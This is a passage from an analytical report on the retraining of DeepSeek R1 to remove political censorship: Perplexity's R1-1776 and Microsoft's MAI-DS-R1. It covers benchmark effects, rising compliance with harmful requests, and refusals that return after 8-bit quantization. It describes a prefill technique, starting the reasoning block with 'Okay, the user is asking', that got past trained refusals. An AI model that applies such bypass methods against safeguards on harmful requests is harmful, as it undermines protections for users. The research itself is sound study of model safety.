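Perplexity then checked whether the retraining had damaged R1's other abilities. On three public benchmarks of knowledge, reading and maths, the two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a point. On the AIME maths competition, the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, a drop of about a third of a problem on average. Perplexity concludes that the retraining did not affect R1's core reasoning. But all four benchmarks are in English, so they could have missed damage in other languages.

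### Microsoft's larger retrain

Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* lists about 350,000 training examples in several languages on "various topics with reported biases", nearly nine times as many as Perplexity used. It also lists 110,000 safety examples from the public training data of Tulu 3, the model family whose known refusals Rager and colleagues used to test their search program. Microsoft finished collecting its data and began training in March 2025, according to Microsoft (2025), no more than two months before it released the model.

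Unlike Perplexity, Microsoft says where its answers came from. It gave the questions to R1, which wrote both the reasoning and the answers. Microsoft doesn't say how it got R1 to answer questions that the model normally blocks, or whether it discarded bad answers. R1 usually gives a full answer once it starts to reason, so Microsoft may only have had to make it reason. Microsoft could also have put background material in the prompts, in which case some of the facts came from that material rather than from R1.

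Microsoft compared its own model with R1 and R1-1776. The political test used about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on subjects that R1 had blocked. Microsoft scored the answers for "satisfaction", its own 0-to-4 measure of how relevant an answer is to the question.

| | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Satisfaction with the answers | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
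| Harmful requests that succeeded, of 320 | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| School maths problems in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| The same problems in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

The extra data made almost no difference to how often the model answered, since the gap between 99.1% and 99.3% is about seven prompts. This independent figure for R1-1776 is also close to the 100% Perplexity reported, which makes Perplexity's claim more credible.

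MAI-DS-R1 did much better on satisfaction, which suggests that a model can stop refusing and still give answers that miss the point. The measure is hard to interpret, though, because Microsoft designed it and used it to compare its own model with a competitor's. Blocked answers also seem to receive some credit. Even if R1 had scored the maximum of 4 on all of the 30.7% of prompts it answered, those would have contributed only 1.23 to its average of 1.68, so its template answers must have averaged at least 0.65.

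R1-1776 complied with about 13 more of the 320 harmful requests than R1 did, and the clearest rise was in misinformation, from 50% to 65%. Perplexity therefore removed nearly all of the political control with only a small loss of general safety. Microsoft's retraining made its model more willing to discuss politics but less willing to help with harm. Both results fit the earlier evidence that R1's political controls are largely separate from its ordinary safety training.

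R1-1776's lower score in Chinese maths is the only sign of serious damage. It solved 21 fewer of the test's 250 problems than R1 did. A gap that large between two equally good models would arise by chance about once in 100 comparisons. But Microsoft's table has 21 rows of benchmark scores, so if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such gap would be about one in five. The drop may therefore be partly luck. If it is real, Perplexity's training data are a likely cause, because MAI-DS-R1 went through much more retraining and its score in Chinese rose slightly.

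### A check on 10,030 questions

Naseh and colleagues used Perplexity's API to ask R1-1776 all 10,030 questions that R1 had censored. R1-1776 didn't refuse any of them or respond to any with a slogan.

They compared it with a method that needs no retraining. R1 often starts its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", so they began the reasoning block with that phrase and let the model continue. If it still didn't reason, they repeated the phrase. This got full answers to 97.86% of the questions. In the other 215 cases, R1 refused outright 13 times and reasoned at length but withheld the answer 202 times.

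Retraining did better by about two percentage points on the share of questions answered, but worse on accuracy. The researchers took 600 of the questions, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and asked two OpenAI models which answer was more accurate. They also asked GPT-4.1 which answer was closer to that of o3-mini-high, another OpenAI model, which they treated as relatively unbiased about China.

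| What the judge had to choose | Chose R1 | Chose R1-1776 |
|---|---|---|
| The more accurate answer, judged by GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| The more accurate answer, judged by o3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| The answer closer to o3-mini-high's, judged by GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 30.2% |

One question, for example, was about Qin Yongmin, a veteran dissident. R1-1776 described him as a student leader in the Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08. GPT-4.1 preferred R1's answer, which dated the start of his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and described him as a signatory of the charter.

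These percentages don't show how many answers contained errors, because the judges had to pick one answer even if both were accurate or both were wrong. Asking the judges about accuracy also favours caution. An answer that leaves out a death toll can't get it wrong, so R1 could win a comparison by omitting the fact the user most wanted. No human checked the 600 pairs, and a model judge may favour an answer that resembles its own.

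Still, both judges preferred R1 by margins too large to be chance, and retraining could plausibly reduce accuracy. If Perplexity's training answers contained many facts that R1 didn't know, R1 may have learned to make specific claims about dissidents and protests whether or not it knew them to be true. Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 would be a good test, because it was trained on answers that R1 wrote. If MAI-DS-R1 made fewer errors than R1-1776 on the same 600 questions, the source of the training answers would be a likely cause.

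### The refusals that came back at eight bits

Perplexity also retrained the 70B Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Rager and colleagues ran their search for forbidden subjects on two copies of the retrained model: the published version, with 16-bit weights, and a version quantized to 8 bits, which takes half the memory.

The 8-bit copy refused requests in ten groups of topics, including Taiwan, human rights, COVID-19 and censorship, while the 16-bit copy refused none of them. When the researchers asked each to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy reasoned about the question and described the protests. The 8-bit copy left its reasoning block empty and began, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."

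That is R1's stock refusal, word for word. A model that had become less capable when quantized to eight bits might have given vague or muddled answers, but it would hardly have produced this sentence. Perplexity's training had evidently left the old response in the weights and made a different one more likely.

The problem also affected Perplexity's customers. Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals on Perplexity's API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was running a quantized version of the model, while the company had tested the unquantized one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, seven weeks after the release. Naseh and colleagues found no refusals on the same API, but they don't say when they tested it. Their paper cites web pages visited on 23 April, so they may have run the test after the fix.

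### How rounding could undo the training

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of values. In the simplest version the values are evenly spaced, a distance $\Delta$ apart, and a weight $w$ becomes

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right).$$

Retraining often changes each weight only slightly. In *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a discussion on an AI research forum, one suggestion is that the changes were small compared with $\Delta$, so that rounding simply removed them. Suppose $\Delta$ is 0.004 and retraining adds 0.0004 to every weight:

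| | Weight before retraining | Weight after retraining | Both after rounding | Change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical weight | 0.0812 | 0.0816 | 0.080 and 0.080 | None |
| Weight near a rounding boundary | 0.0818 | 0.0822 | 0.080 and 0.084 | 0.004 |

If the original weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, rounding removes the change from about nine in ten weights and makes it ten times larger in the rest, which cross a boundary. The average change is still 0.0004, but the loss of precision might or might not be enough to bring the refusals back.

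The result is different if the original weights were already permitted values. If retraining moved a weight from 0.0800 to 0.0804, rounding would return it to 0.0800, and it would reverse every other change this small. According to the forum discussion, DeepSeek trained R1 in an 8-bit format. Rounding the full-size R1-1776 to that format could therefore restore much of the original R1.

This explanation fits the 70B model less well, because that model is a Llama and its weights were never limited to DeepSeek's 8-bit values. For the 70B model, it seems more likely that the new behaviour was fragile and any numerical error could have broken it, as the same discussion also suggested. At the very start of a response, R1 and its distilled versions either begin to reason or close the thinking block. If retraining had made reasoning only slightly more likely, a small error could have caused the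 model to close the block instead and refuse as before.

Anyone with a few GPUs could test these explanations on the 70B model, since the weights from before and after Perplexity's training are both public. Comparing the two sets would show how large the changes were. If adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error brought the refusals back as reliably as rounding does, the new behaviour was fragile; otherwise, something specific to rounding was responsible.

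The forum discussion also mentions research on unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. Quantization can reverse some unlearning methods too, so the relapse may be a general weakness of light retraining that has little to do with politics.

Perplexity's page for the full-size R1-1776 links to 12 quantized versions, which most people would need because they could not afford to run the full model. Nobody seems to have published political tests of these versions. Hosted versions of the retrained models have also become harder to find. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* states that no provider has served Microsoft's model there since December 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석* lists no public API for R1-1776.

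### Whether the retraining holds in Chinese

An early test suggested that R1-1776 was much less open in Chinese. TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that a developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, such as one for an essay on censorship under the Great Firewall. R1-1776 refused many of the requests in Chinese.

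Xlr8harder called this a "generalization failure", meaning that what the model learned from Perplexity's examples did not fully carry over to Chinese. He suggested that the shortage of critical writing in Chinese training text made the problem worse. Perplexity's examples may also have included little Chinese, because the prompts came from its own users. Claude translated the requests into Chinese, and xlr8harder could not check the translations himself.

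Quantization is another possible explanation. TechCrunch published its report on 20 March 2025, when Perplexity may still have been serving the quantized version. If xlr8harder used Perplexity's API, he may have tested a model that had partly returned to its old behaviour. Quantization alone would not explain a difference between languages, since Rager and colleagues saw its effect in both English and Chinese. But R1's controls are at least as strong in Chinese, so their partial return could show up more often in that language.

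Later evidence is more favourable to Perplexity. The unquantized 70B model answered in both languages on all ten topic groups. In Microsoft's test, R1-1776 failed on only about 30 of 3,300 prompts. Microsoft doesn't break the result down by language, but if Chinese was one of the 11 languages and had an equal share of about 300 prompts, R1-1776 failed on at most about 10% of the Chinese prompts, even if all its failures were in Chinese.

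Neither test used xlr8harder's requests, and writing a critical essay is a different task from answering a question. Running his 50 requests in both languages on the 16-bit and 8-bit copies of the 70B model would show how much of the problem came from quantization.

### What the removal proves

Perplexity and Microsoft changed only R1's weights, and its political answers changed, so most of the control that the two companies measured must have been in the weights. Tests of downloaded copies had already pointed to the same conclusion. The retrains also give an idea of how much work it takes to change the behaviour.

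Retraining R1 took Perplexity about a month and 40,000 examples. That is modest for a company, but Naseh and colleagues say academic researchers lack the resources to retrain a model this large. Neither company has published what it spent on computing. Far fewer examples could be enough, since ten made a small Qwen model censor most questions about Taiwan, but nobody seems to have published a test of R1 with smaller sets.

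The success of the retraining doesn't show how DeepSeek installed the control, because the same examples could have worked against any of the likely causes:

- If R1 had picked up official language from state media in pretraining, the new examples would have made it favour other accounts that it had also read.
- If it had imitated template answers in fine-tuning, it would have imitated Perplexity's answers instead.
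- If a reward model had taught it to avoid factual answers, the new examples would have made those answers likely again.

The number of examples it took is not much of a clue either, because a habit from any stage might be strong or weak.

Lin calls R1's controls a "substantial but partly editable component" of what the model has learned, rejecting both the idea that post-training is a filter over a neutral model and the idea that the controls are a permanent part of R1's nature. The relapse at eight bits also suggests that the controls are only partly editable. Lin also writes that DeepSeek aligned R1 through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning under state-mandated constraints. That may well be true, but the retrains are not evidence for it.

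For the 70B model only, the refusal's return at eight bits is slightly stronger evidence about the source of the control than its removal is. It further suggests that DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples contained the refusal.

### Whether it replaced one slant with another

Some users objected that Perplexity had replaced R1's Chinese bias with an American one. In *Ethical Issue(s)*, a complaint on the model's Hugging Face page, Fizzarolli (2025) called it weird to publish "such a nationalist-themed model", since 1776 is the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Another user in the thread added that Perplexity's chief executive had called the model "Americanized". *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), a personal essay, argues that the company had "merely rebranded" the bias.

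Defenders in the same thread replied that there is nothing wrong with removing obvious censorship, and that the name could refer to freedom of speech. One user accepted the model but disliked the name, and pointed out that people also retrain American models to remove their makers' restrictions.

The model's name is poor evidence of how it answers, and neither the complaint nor the essay tests its answers. The objection is also stronger for some questions than for others. It is a matter of record that soldiers shot civilians in Beijing in 1989, and a model that says so hasn't adopted an American position. But whether Taiwan should be independent is a political dispute, and retraining could easily replace one government's view with another's. Perplexity's 300 topics included both kinds of question, and its test for evasive answers would not have detected one-sided answers.

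R1-1776's answers were usually further from o3-mini-high's than R1's were, which gives the critics some support. Naseh and colleagues suggest that R1-1776 may still be biased. But o3-mini-high is American, so if Perplexity had simply made R1 more like American models, its answers should have moved closer to o3-mini-high's. R1-1776 might be more hostile to the Chinese government than American models are, or it might just be less accurate or write in a different style. The errors about Qin Yongmin make him a more prominent dissident than he was, which would fit a slant against the Chinese government, but this is only one example.

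Microsoft's method reduces the risk of importing another country's views, since R1 wrote the training answers. Some risk remains because Microsoft chose the topics and may have chosen among the answers. Microsoft also warns that MAI-DS-R1 may retain biases from the original R1.

Matched questions about different countries, such as Frank's pairing of Tiananmen with Kent State, would be a fairer test than a comparison with one American model. Researchers could put them to R1-1776, MAI-DS-R1 and an R1 forced to reason before answering, and have people who don't know which model wrote each answer check the facts and the tone. If R1-1776 exaggerated the Chinese government's abuses but described American ones accurately, the critics would be right. If its errors were equally common on both sides of the pairs, the retraining would have made it less reliable without giving it a new political slant.
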